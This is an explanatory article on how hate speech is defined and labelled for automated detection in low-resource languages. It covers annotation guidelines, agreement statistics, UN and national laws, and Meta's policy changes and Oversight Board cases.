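# Defining hate speech for automated detection in low-resource languages: laws, cultures and annotation guidelines

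## How posts are labelled and how agreement is measured

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find posts that attack people for their religion, ethnicity or some other shared trait. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to remove and which to pass to a human moderator. Researchers and civil society groups use it to track rising tension, for instance before an election. The software is usually a classifier, a program that labels each post, for example as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Developers train it on posts already labelled by people, called annotators. The annotators follow an annotation guideline, a set of written instructions that defines hate speech and gives some examples. Developers who use a general-purpose language model instead still need labelled posts to test how well it works.

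Governments, platforms and researchers have never agreed on one definition of hate speech, and English has had far more attention than any other language. A team that wants a classifier for Burmese, Amharic or Swahili therefore has to borrow a definition made for other places or write its own, then check that its annotators apply it consistently.

### From a post to a classifier

Researchers can't read every post on a platform, so they need a way to choose which ones annotators will see. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 used keyword sampling, in which researchers list words that often occur in hateful posts and collect posts containing them. A list that includes "parasites" would pick up a Facebook post saying that the traders from across the river are parasites who should go back where they came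 from, but it would miss a post that makes the same point through a proverb or a local nickname. Whoever draws up the list is therefore already applying a definition of hate speech before annotation begins, by deciding which groups and which insults count.

The next step is the annotation guideline, which should state the definition of hate speech. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides the work into seven decisions, from the definition to the rule for combining labels, and urges dataset builders to disclose each one. Builders do not always disclose even the definition. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 had no stated definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 had their own.

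The label for the post about the traders depends heavily on whether the guideline treats "from across the river" as referring to an ethnic group or only a place, and on whether it counts telling people to leave as an attack or covers only calls to violence. Where the guideline doesn't settle these points, annotators fall back on their own views, and Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Hate Speech Criteria* that this subjectivity carries over into the model.

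Each annotator then labels the post, and some rule combines their answers into a final label. Developers typically take a language model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text and adjust it on the labelled posts, a step known as fine-tuning. They hold back some of the labelled posts to test the result. The program is given the labels but not the definition the annotators used. If the annotators all decided that people from across the river are not an ethnic group, the classifier will reproduce that decision, and it will be marked correct in testing because the same annotators labelled the test posts.

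### What scarcity changes

A low-resource language has little labelled text and few language tools for training software, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no consensus on the term. Some papers used it for a lack of data or tools, while others used it to refer to money, official status, the number of speakers or experts, or a community's say over what others build for it. That literature classes Quechua as low-resource, though it has millions of speakers.

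A classifier may not need many labels. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, trained models on samples of 10 to 2,000 posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, which they used as stand-ins for languages with less data. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages performance on hateful and non-hateful posts and has a maximum of 1. An Italian model reached 0.40 with 20 labelled posts, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000. A multilingual model first trained on 20,000 English posts reached 0.63 with only 20 Italian posts. This helps small projects, but it also means that a few hundred judgements by a few people can determine most of what a classifier does.

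Collecting a few hundred suitable posts is difficult because hateful posts are rare in ordinary traffic. In the Italian dataset, 41.8% of the posts were hateful. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, drawn as representative samples of eight large languages. The study estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 29,000 random posts to find 84 hateful ones, roughly the number in a sample of 200 from the Italian dataset. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found only 49 hateful tweets in its random sample and acknowledged that this made its results on that sample uncertain. Keyword sampling yields more hateful posts, but *HateDay* (2024), which tested detectors on a representative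 day of Twitter, reports that the usual datasets make detectors look better than they are.

Annotators are scarce too. For English, a team can hire through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many people do small paid tasks. Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, point out that such platforms do not cover every language and region, and that a speaker of the language may still lack the political and social knowledge the task requires. Teams therefore recruit annotators themselves. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on online gender-based violence, recruited its annotators through partner civil society groups in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. Two people labelled the posts in each language and an expert reviewed them. For African French, the two were a woman from Benin and a woman from Nigeria. With so few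 annotators, one person's reading of a guideline can move a large share of the labels, and replacing someone halfway through, as happened with the Swahili posts, can change how the guideline is applied.

### Agreement scores

Researchers usually support their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators working independently give the same post the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts on which two annotators match. This measure includes matches that happen by chance. Two annotators who never read the posts, and who each answer "not hate speech" at random 95% of the time, will agree on about 90% of them.

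Cohen's kappa takes luck into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' shares of "hate speech" labels plus the product of their shares of "not hate speech" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can also be negative.

In an invented example, two annotators, A and B, label 100 posts and disagree about exactly one. In one version, about half the posts are hateful. In the other, A labels one post hateful and B labels none.

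| | Half the posts hateful | One hateful post in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hate speech" | 49 | 0 |
| Only A says "hate speech" | 1 | 1 |
| Both say "not hate speech" | 50 | 99 |
| Observed agreement | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance agreement | (0.50 × 0.49) + (0.50 × 0.51) = 0.50 | (0.01 × 0) + (0.99 × 1) = 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98 | 0 / 0.01 = 0 |

The annotators agree on 99 posts in both cases, yet kappa drops from nearly perfect to zero. This is called the prevalence effect. When one label is very rare, the agreement expected by chance is so high that actual agreement can barely exceed it. Nkemelu and colleagues use the 99-to-1 case to explain why they reported percentage agreement for their Burmese posts. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show that 85% agreement can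 give a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32, depending on the balance of the labels, and that 90% agreement can give −0.05. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, reports kappas of 0.000 on batches where one annotator had given every item the same label.

The kappa of 0 in the right-hand column still matters, because B could have given the same labels without reading any of the 100 posts. A and B agreed on which posts were harmless but disagreed on the only post that either of them called hateful. If B had marked that post and one other as hateful, percentage agreement would still be 99%, but kappa would be 0.66. A kappa that depends this heavily on so few labels is weak evidence of either good or poor agreement. Agreement should instead be measured on a sample with enough hateful posts, or reported separately for the hateful label, as Cicchetti and Feinstein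 proposed in 1990. That separate score is twice the number of posts both annotators called hateful, divided by the total number of "hate speech" labels they gave. It is 0.99 in the left-hand column and 0 in the right.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. AC1 is 0.99 for the right-hand column but, like the raw percentage, it can mask disagreement about the rarer label.

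Cohen's kappa works only for two annotators. With three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. For each post they count the pairs of annotators who agree and divide by all the possible pairs, so that a two-to-one split among three people scores one third. They average this over all posts and put the average into the formula above as observed agreement; chance agreement now comes from the overall share of each label. Krippendorff's alpha starts from the other end:

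alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha has the practical advantage of still working when some annotators have skipped some posts. The prevalence effect applies to both measures, and alpha for the right-hand column is also 0.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) cautions that scores from different measures are not always comparable and that verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial" rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval with every score. When a sample contains only a handful of hateful posts, the interval would often be more informative than the score itself.

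### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that different annotators label the same post in the same way. Validity is separate, and means that the label captures what it should. If a guideline said "mark every post containing the word 'parasites'", annotators would agree almost perfectly. But they would also mark posts about tapeworms and posts by the traders complaining of the insult, and they would miss every threat that didn't use the word. Less crude versions of this happen. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that a homogeneous group of experts may agree because its members share a bias.

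Agreement scores cannot reveal such a fault, so the evidence has to come from outside the annotator pool, for example from lawyers, members of the targeted group or an independent test. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues tested a model trained on English tweets and then on 2,000 Arabic ones. It scored 0.70 on held-back tweets from the same Arabic dataset, but 0.26 on a separate suite of Arabic test cases written to cover different kinds of hate. A program that never answers "hateful" would score 0.23 on that suite. Testing on the held-back tweets alone would have missed this weakness, which may be due as much to the choice of tweets in the dataset as to their labels.

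### Two kinds of guideline

The meaning of a low agreement score depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one given definition and set aside their own view. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own judgement and researchers keep the differences as data. To show the contrast, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets.

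| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, the short definition (middle row) did not improve agreement; annotators who received it behaved much like those who had only their own feelings to go on. Only the detailed guidance raised the score. The experiment used English-language material and did not test whether the detailed guidelines set the right boundary for hate speech, but it suggests that copying a one-sentence definition into a project's instructions gives annotators little guidance.

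Under a prescriptive guideline, low agreement is a problem to fix, because either annotators misapplied the instructions or the instructions have a gap. Under a descriptive guideline, low agreement may be the finding itself, since people differ about what is hateful, but the score cannot distinguish real disagreement from careless annotation. Khurana and colleagues argue that most existing datasets should be prescriptive because they are meant to train classifiers that give a single answer, yet many use definitions loose enough to let in personal opinion. They accept that some disagreement will remain however the definition is worded, as it does among legal experts, and want to limit it to borderline cases.

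A descriptive dataset that represents a population needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues cite one project that recruited 641 people to annotate 15 posts. A team working on a low-resource language with two annotators cannot do this, but it can train them to apply one definition consistently. Whoever writes that definition then has a great deal of power over the result.

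### When annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators label the post about the traders hateful and a third does not. The most common way to settle this is a majority vote, which Wang and colleagues counted in 48 of their 135 datasets. It suits a prescriptive project, where a lone dissenter has probably made a mistake. But when the dissenter is the only annotator who knows that "from across the river" is local code for an ethnic group, the vote discards the best-informed label. Two annotators who disagree cannot produce a majority, so teams bring in another person, as 27 datasets did, or have the annotators discuss the post, as 8 did. Discussion brings out local knowledge, but teams have to calculate any agreement score from the labels given beforehand, because later labels are no longer independent.

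Nine datasets leave out the disputed posts. This gives clean labels, but it makes the task easier than the one a classifier will face in use, where some posts are ambiguous. Where hateful posts are rare, it can also leave the dataset with none. In the right-hand column of the invented example, dropping the one disputed post leaves 99 harmless posts and perfect agreement.

The remaining option is to keep every label. Bhandari describes how Google's Perspective API, a commercial tool for scoring comments, is trained on the proportion of annotators who find a text toxic. If 3 in 10 do, the text's training value is 0.3. This method preserves minority views and identifies the hard cases. With two annotators, however, the only possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1. A platform using the scores must still choose a threshold for removing posts.

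## The United Nations definition and why no law settles the question

A team that needs a definition for its annotators can borrow the one the United Nations published in 2019 in its Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech. It covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Annotators still have to decide how to interpret every part of this one-sentence definition.

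The UN's full definition, reprinted in its online explainer *Understanding hate speech*, begins with "any kind of communication in speech, writing or behaviour". This covers memes, gestures and symbols as well as text. A classifier that reads only text would miss a cartoon that shows the traders from across the river as rats, with the caption "market day".

The communication must be one that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language", so contemptuous language is enough without an outright attack. The UN's detailed guidance from 2020 defines "pejorative" as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning, and "discriminatory" as biased, bigoted or intolerant. Calling the traders parasites clearly qualifies. "Traders from across the river always cheat you" is harder to classify, because it is a prejudiced generalisation but many people would dismiss it as a grumble. The definition sets no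 minimum level of severity and does not depend on the speaker's intent, the size of the audience or the likely effect.

The language must also concern people "on the basis of who they are". A customer who calls a trader a thief over missing change is insulting him for something he did. If the customer writes that people like him are all thieves because of where they come from, that is hate speech under the UN definition.

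Finally, the definition lists the traits it covers as "religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or other identity factor". The last three words leave the list open, and the UN's 2020 guidance adds examples such as language, disability and sexual orientation. This removes one difficulty with the post about the traders, because annotators don't have to decide whether people from across the river are an ethnic group. But if coming from across a river counts, an annotator may reasonably wonder whether a trade, a political party or a football club does too. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, acknowledges this looseness in *Special considerations for hate speech*, where it calls hate speech an umbrella term and not a clear category.

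### What states have to prohibit

The UN wrote the strategy as a common framework for its own agencies, and it does not bind governments. The binding rules are in treaties, and most of them are much narrower.

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Contempt for a group is not enough unless the speaker is urging an audience towards one of these. The article covers only national, racial and religious hatred, so it creates no duty to prohibit incitement on grounds of gender, disability or sexual orientation, although these are in the UN's policy definition or its guidance.

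The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965) goes further in one respect, because its Article 4 requires states to make it an offence to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, even if nobody is being incited to act. States must also outlaw incitement to racial discrimination or violence. They must do both with due regard to other rights, including free expression, and the article covers only race, colour and ethnic origin. The post about the traders might therefore fall under Article 4 if "from across the river" refers to an ethnic group, but falls outside it if the phrase refers only to a place.

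In its 2020 guidance, the UN fits its wide definition to these narrower duties by sorting hate speech into three levels of severity. States must prohibit speech at the top level, which covers direct and public incitement to genocide and the incitement described in Article 20(2). They may restrict speech at the intermediate level, which includes some threats and harassment, but only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and no further than necessary. Speech at the bottom level must stay legal even if it is offensive or shocking. The UN places blasphemy and the denial of historical atrocities here, unless they also amount to incitement.

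A dataset with a single "hate speech" label based on the UN definition mixes all three levels. A classifier trained on it might be useful for tracking hostility before an election, but a government that used it to decide whom to prosecute would also target people for speech that the UN wants to remain legal.

### The Rabat test and what one post reveals

Article 20(2) doesn't explain how a court should distinguish incitement from an offensive opinion. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, held four regional workshops on this problem in 2011, and experts meeting in Morocco adopted the conclusions on 5 October 2012 as OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012). The plan contains a six-part test. According to a one-page summary, *Threshold test* (2022), a statement should meet all six parts before it counts as a crime, because limits on expression must remain exceptional.

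Courts can call witnesses and order a platform to hand over data. Annotators usually have only the text.

| Factor | What a court considers | What the text of one post reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions when the speaker made the statement | Very little, unless the post mentions an event |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing and influence over the audience | Usually nothing |
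| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; carelessness is not enough | Something, if there is an explicit call to act; irony and quotation confuse it |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the statement is, and its style and arguments | Most of what matters, to a reader who knows the local code words |
| Extent | How public the statement was, how it spread and how many people it reached | Nothing |
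| Likelihood of harm | Whether there was a reasonable probability that the audience would act, and how soon | Little, since this depends largely on the other factors |

Annotators can therefore judge content, and sometimes intent, from the text. A project can help them further by showing them the date, the rest of the thread and the size of the account's following, but it still needs annotators who can interpret that information. UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment*, which adapts the Rabat test for work with refugees and stateless people, advises that assessors should have a deep understanding of the language, culture and politics involved.

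Annotators can disagree because only some of them have this knowledge. Someone who knows that a crowd burned the traders' stalls last week will rate the post as more dangerous than someone who doesn't, even though both understand every word. The label can also become outdated. A year later the same words may carry much less risk, but a classifier trained on the text will score them as before.

For these reasons, "incitement under Article 20(2)" is a poor label for a dataset of isolated posts. Annotators can more reliably mark what is in the text, such as a comparison with vermin or a demand that a group leave, and pass the legal question to someone who has the other facts.

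### Why states never agreed

After decades, governments have still not written a general definition of hate speech into international law. *The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech*, by the Geneva think tank Universal Rights Group, traces the deadlock to disagreement over how to combat religious intolerance. The European Union, the United States and other Western states championed freedom of expression. From 1999, many Muslim-majority states backed UN resolutions against "defamation of religions", which would have protected beliefs as well as believers. In 2011, the two sides reached a compromise at the Human Rights Council that dropped the phrase but did not define hate speech.

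Religion is only part of the disagreement. A hate speech law has to balance free expression against public order and the dignity of the people attacked, and countries balance these differently, partly because of their histories. The United States, Germany and South Africa are all constitutional democracies with strong courts, but the post about the traders would have a different legal status in each.

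American law gives the most weight to speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had verbally abused Black and Jewish people at a filmed rally and talked about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

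That rule applies regardless of who the target is. American law has other exceptions, such as genuine threats against particular people, but no category called hate speech. The post about the traders would be lawful in the United States because it doesn't urge anyone to break the law immediately. When the United States ratified the two treaties, in 1992 and 1994, it entered reservations so that neither Article 20 nor Article 4 would require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

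Section 130 of the German Criminal Code protects dignity and public order. The German text in *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018) describes two ways of committing the offence. The first is inciting hatred against a group or calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it. The second is attacking people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming the group. In both cases, the person must act in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace, but prosecutors do not need to prove that a disturbance happened or was about to. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

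A German court would probably examine "parasites" closely, because Nazi propaganda used the word for Jews. It would also have to decide whether the insult was grave enough to deny the traders' human dignity, a stricter test than the UN's "pejorative". Parliament adopted the modern form of the offence in 1960, after a wave of antisemitic vandalism, and added an explicit ban on Holocaust denial in 1994. That ban also depends on a risk to the public peace, but it covers speech that the UN would otherwise place at its lowest level.

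The wording of Section 130 keeps changing, so a guideline that copies it can go out of date. The English version in UNODC's *Section 130* covers attacks on "segments of the population". The later German text also names national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and protects individuals attacked for belonging to one. "Segments of the population" was already broad, so a team using the old translation would miss few groups, but its annotators might miss abuse of a single person. The consequences of a conviction may change as well. Rath (2026) reported in *Strafrechtsverschärfung* in October that the federal government had put forward a bill under which people sentenced to at least a year for this offence could lose the right to stand for election.

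South Africa's post-apartheid constitution protects free expression, but not advocacy of hatred based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion that constitutes incitement to cause harm. Parliament went further in the Equality Act of 2000, a civil law that also prohibited words showing a clear intention to be "hurtful". Courts gave conflicting rulings on the Act for two decades, as the Helen Suzman Foundation's *Hurtful, Harmful, Hateful* recounts.

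In *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission and Another* (2021), the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the word "hurtful" from the hate speech provision of South Africa's Equality Act. According to Power Law's *Constitutional Court rules on the constitutionality of the hate speech provision*, the case began with Jon Qwelane's newspaper column of July 2008, "Call me names – but gay is not okay", which ran with a cartoon comparing gay people to animals. The South African Human Rights Commission received 350 complaints and the press ombud another 1,000. The rest of the prohibition survived, as Marais (2023) explains in *Hate Speech in the Equality Act Following the Constitutional Court Judgment*, and the court still found that the column was hate speech. The remaining provision bans words that a reasonable reader would take to show a clear intention to be harmful or incite harm,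 and to promote or propagate hatred.

The court also said that the ban should not reach private conversations, but that limit proved less firm than it looked. On 7 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled on a white businessman who had used a racial slur about Black people in remarks to a white associate, who passed them on to a Black business partner. *Private words, public consequences* (2026), a law firm's commentary in the Mail & Guardian, reports that the judges found the private remarks to be hate speech and also harassment of the associate.

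South Africa also has a criminal statute, the *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023*, which is not yet in force. It would punish hate speech with a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The offence keeps the reasonable-reader test and defines harm as substantial detriment that "objectively and severely undermines the human dignity" of the target. Art, scholarship, fair reporting and religious teaching in good faith are exempt unless they advocate hatred that constitutes incitement to cause harm.

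The Act lists sixteen protected traits for hate crimes, such as a racist assault, but only ten for hate speech. The shorter list omits age, culture, disability, language, occupation and political affiliation. A post attacking the traders for being traders would therefore fall outside the hate speech offence, while one attacking them as migrants, or for their social origin, could fall within it. A team that used the hate crime list to label hate speech would mislabel posts.

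President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Act in May 2024, but it could not take effect without regulations. De Barros (2026) reported in *South Africa's Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act* on 2 December that the regulations had reached Parliament. If Parliament doesn't approve them within 60 days, they count as approved under the Act. A justice department official expected the law to take effect in January or February 2027, but the president still has to proclaim a date. Until the law takes effect, hate speech in South Africa is mainly a civil matter.

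### Content, intent and harm

Legal scholars also classify definitions by what makes the speech wrong. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) takes three approaches from Marwick and Miller. A content-based definition covers words and symbols that society generally considers offensive to a group. An intent-based definition requires that the speaker meant to incite hatred or violence and had no legitimate message. A harm-based definition covers speech that harms the victim, such as by causing stress, loss of self-esteem or exclusion from mainstream society.

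Real laws combine these criteria. *Brandenburg* requires both intent and a likely result. Section 130 covers insulting content, but only where it attacks dignity and could disturb the peace. South African law combines intent with harm. The UN's policy definition is the most purely content-based of the texts described here, which helps explain why it is so broad and why it is the easiest to apply when only the post is available.

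A content-based guideline still needs a rule for quotation, so that annotators don't mark the traders' own complaints about the insult as hate speech. Intent is harder to label, because annotators have to guess at a stranger's state of mind. The South African wording partly avoids this problem by letting annotators ask what a reasonable reader would take the post to mean. That question is much easier for them to answer, though the guideline still has to specify which community the reader belongs to. Harm mostly lies outside the text, so an annotator from the targeted group may recognise it quickly while one from another group doesn't see it, even if both apply the instructions correctly.

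Guidelines that unintentionally mix the approaches can lead annotators to apply different criteria. If annotators have to find posts that are "offensive and intended to cause harm", one may consider only the offensive word, another may look for a motive and a third may think about the victim. A low kappa would show that they disagreed, but not which part of the instruction divided them. Separate questions for content, apparent intent and likely harm would take longer to answer, but would show where they disagreed.

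### Whether there should be one standard

Some organisations want national laws to converge. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 recommends in *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2012) that every state put the Article 20(2) prohibition into domestic law and apply a six-part test to all incitement cases. The proposal appeals to a free-expression group because it sets a high threshold. Governments can easily use vague laws against insult or causing division to prosecute their critics, and a strict common test would rule out many such cases.

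Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, calls the lack of a universal definition the most fundamental obstacle to automated detection. Researchers often cannot reproduce each other's results when datasets use the same term for different things or different terms for the same thing.

Any single legal standard would remove protections or freedoms that people in some countries now have. If every country adopted the Rabat threshold as its only rule, people in Germany would lose protection against degrading insults that do not incite others. If every country banned all speech that meets the UN's policy definition, the United States would have to abandon *Brandenburg*, and governments elsewhere would gain an offence they could apply very broadly. Local events also tend to drive demands for stronger laws. A commentary in the Daily Maverick (2026) called for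 South Africa to bring its criminal provisions into operation because of that year's wave of xenophobia. American case law would do little to help the migrants affected.

The Rabat test partly meets these objections because it standardises the questions a court considers while letting the answers depend on local circumstances. This works well for judges but helps much less with annotation, where the team has to write down the local answers. Agreement is most realistic at the top of the UN's scale. An open call to attack an ethnic group is unlawful in Germany and South Africa, and also in the United States if the speaker intends imminent violence and is likely to cause it. No treaty settles how to label posts like the one about the traders, so the team has to choose a law or policy to follow and record it in the guideline, with the version and date of the text it used.

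## How platform rules and research definitions differ

A team that doesn't want to tie its labels to one country's law can borrow a definition from a platform's rules or from an earlier research project. Both suit annotation better than a criminal statute because they are meant to be applied quickly to large numbers of posts. But platform and research definitions still lead to different labels, often because of details that a one-sentence summary would leave out.

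### Meta's definition

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy, in the version in force in late November 2026, defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. The closed list of characteristics covers race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age is protected only when it appears alongside one of these, and occupation receives some protection on the same condition. The list omits language and political opinion, although an annotator using the UN definition could count either as an "other identity factor".

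Meta's policy sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 includes comparisons with animals or microbes, claims that members of a group are violent criminals or sexual predators, wishes for their death, and slurs, which Meta lists by market. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, insults about character or intelligence, and some kinds of cursing. The policy protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from Tier 1 attacks only.

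The post about the traders from across the river seems to contain both a Tier 1 comparison ("parasites") and a Tier 2 call for exclusion (telling the traders to go back where they came from). If "from across the river" refers to an ethnic group, both parts break the rules. If it refers to migrants, only "parasites" does. If it refers only to a place, the post is probably allowed, unless Meta has decided that people there use the phrase as a stand-in for an ethnic group. The policy provides for such proxies "based on local nuance", but doesn't list them.

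Meta allows users to attack a religion's teachings but not its followers. It makes an exception when an attack on a concept is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination, and applies this exception only when it has information beyond the post itself. It considers whether there is an election or conflict, whether the group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether the speaker is a public figure. These criteria are close to the Rabat factors. Meta also allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it or report on it, and to use slurs about themselves, if their intention is clear.

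### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct". It kept the basic definition and the list of characteristics but shortened the list of what counts as an attack.

| Statement about a protected group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They don't exist, or shouldn't | Tier 1 | Rule deleted |
| Women are household objects; a transgender person is an "it" | Tier 1 | No longer listed |
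| They are thieves, or filthy | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| "I hate them", "I don't respect them" | Tier 2 | No longer listed |
| They are mentally ill, because of their gender or sexual orientation | Tier 2 | Expressly allowed |
| Keep them out of certain bathrooms or sports, because of their sex or gender | Tier 2 in the public text | Expressly allowed |

The third row matters because migrants have protection only from Tier 1, so moving "thieves" and "filthy" to Tier 2 removed their protection from both insults. This reading fits internal guidelines leaked that month, which gave a sentence calling immigrants filthy as an example of permitted speech.

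Meta justifies the exception for mental illness by citing political and religious debate about transgender people and homosexuality. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines had always been political, and that it was "a farce and a lie" to present the new rules as more neutral than the old ones.

The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation, responded in April 2025 with decisions on 11 cases. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for publishing nothing about whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The rewrite did not change the outcome of any of the 11 cases.

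The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) shows that Meta's old policy could be read in different ways. The decision covered two posts that described a transgender woman and a transgender girl as male, one in a women's bathroom and the other after she won a race. All the members agreed that neither post broke the new policy, but they split over the old one. The majority found no direct attack, while a minority thought both posts denied that transgender people exist and called for their exclusion. Meta's unpublished guidance had already permitted calls to exclude people from sports, and in some circumstances from bathrooms, and the Board noted that the new policy at least told users what the rule was.

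The Board asked Meta to study the effects of the rewrite and to remove the word "transgenderism", which the Board did not consider neutral. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether to do either, and the word was still in the policy in November 2026.

### Whole groups, behaviour and soldiers

Tier 1 of Meta's policy does not cover attacks on less than half of a group, and Meta leaves a post up when it is unclear how many people the writer means. A user can therefore write that "some" or "lots of" migrants are rapists. Posts that don't give a quantity are harder to judge.

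Before the European elections of June 2024, a Facebook user posted an image telling people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang-rape specialists". Meta left it up. The Oversight Board ordered its removal because most members read it as a generalisation about immigrants, while the other members found that it neither stated nor implied anything about all or most immigrants. The Board then asked Meta to reverse its presumption and treat an attack as a violation unless it clearly concerned a minority of the group. Meta refused in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), saying that users would have to keep explaining themselves and that it would end up removing legitimate speech.

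The same disagreement arose again in September 2026, in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. A fabricated video showed a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta thought the line referred to some refugees. Most of the Board thought it referred to all of them, and a minority thought its real target was the councillor's supposed opinions. They disagreed even though they all had the policy and far more time than an annotator gets. An annotation guideline therefore needs its own rule for plurals without "all" or "some". The problem may be worse in languages such as Indonesian, where a bare noun can be singular or plural.

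Comparisons with animals can also be ambiguous. In April 2026 a user in Ukraine posted a text in Russian that mocked public outrage about African migrants and complained that Ukrainians were "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's automated systems removed it as dehumanising speech and then rejected the user's appeal, without human review. When the Oversight Board asked about the case, Meta's specialists reversed the decision. They reasoned that the phrase described what some Ukrainians were doing rather than generalising about their inherent qualities, according to the Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026). An annotator who had learned that "cockroaches" is a Tier 1 word would probably have made the same mistake as the software.

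The distinction between people and institutions is hard to apply to armies. "Northland's soldiers are murderers", about an invented country, could accuse a state or attack a nationality. The Board proposed an exception for criminal allegations where words such as "army" or "soldiers" refer to the state. Meta has put off its next update on that proposal until early 2027.

Other large platforms have similar rules, but their lists differ. In 2024, X's list was close to Meta's but did not protect migrants as migrants. TikTok's included tribe and immigration status. YouTube's included immigration status, veterans, and victims of major violent events and their relatives. YouTube also made exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. "Migrants are stupid" could therefore break the rules of TikTok or YouTube but be allowed on Facebook, where it would be a Tier 2 insult.

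### Definitions written for research

Research definitions are usually much shorter than platform rules, and researchers don't have to decide what to remove. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson et al., 2017) defined hate speech as language that shows hatred of a "targeted group", or that the writer means "to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" its members. It did not specify which groups count. Annotators sorted tweets into hate speech, language that was only offensive, and neither, so the definition also had to separate hatred from ordinary rudeness.

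HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) is a set of short English test cases for finding weaknesses in classifiers. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. It lists age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as protected characteristics, but not caste.

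Khurana and colleagues worked with legal and social science scholars to develop five criteria for comparing definitions like these. They don't recommend a single definition. A platform may want a broad one to keep its users comfortable, while software that supports prosecutors should pick out only punishable speech.

The most basic criterion is the choice of target groups, which differs even between neighbouring countries. Belgian law, unlike Dutch law, protects people on the basis of language.

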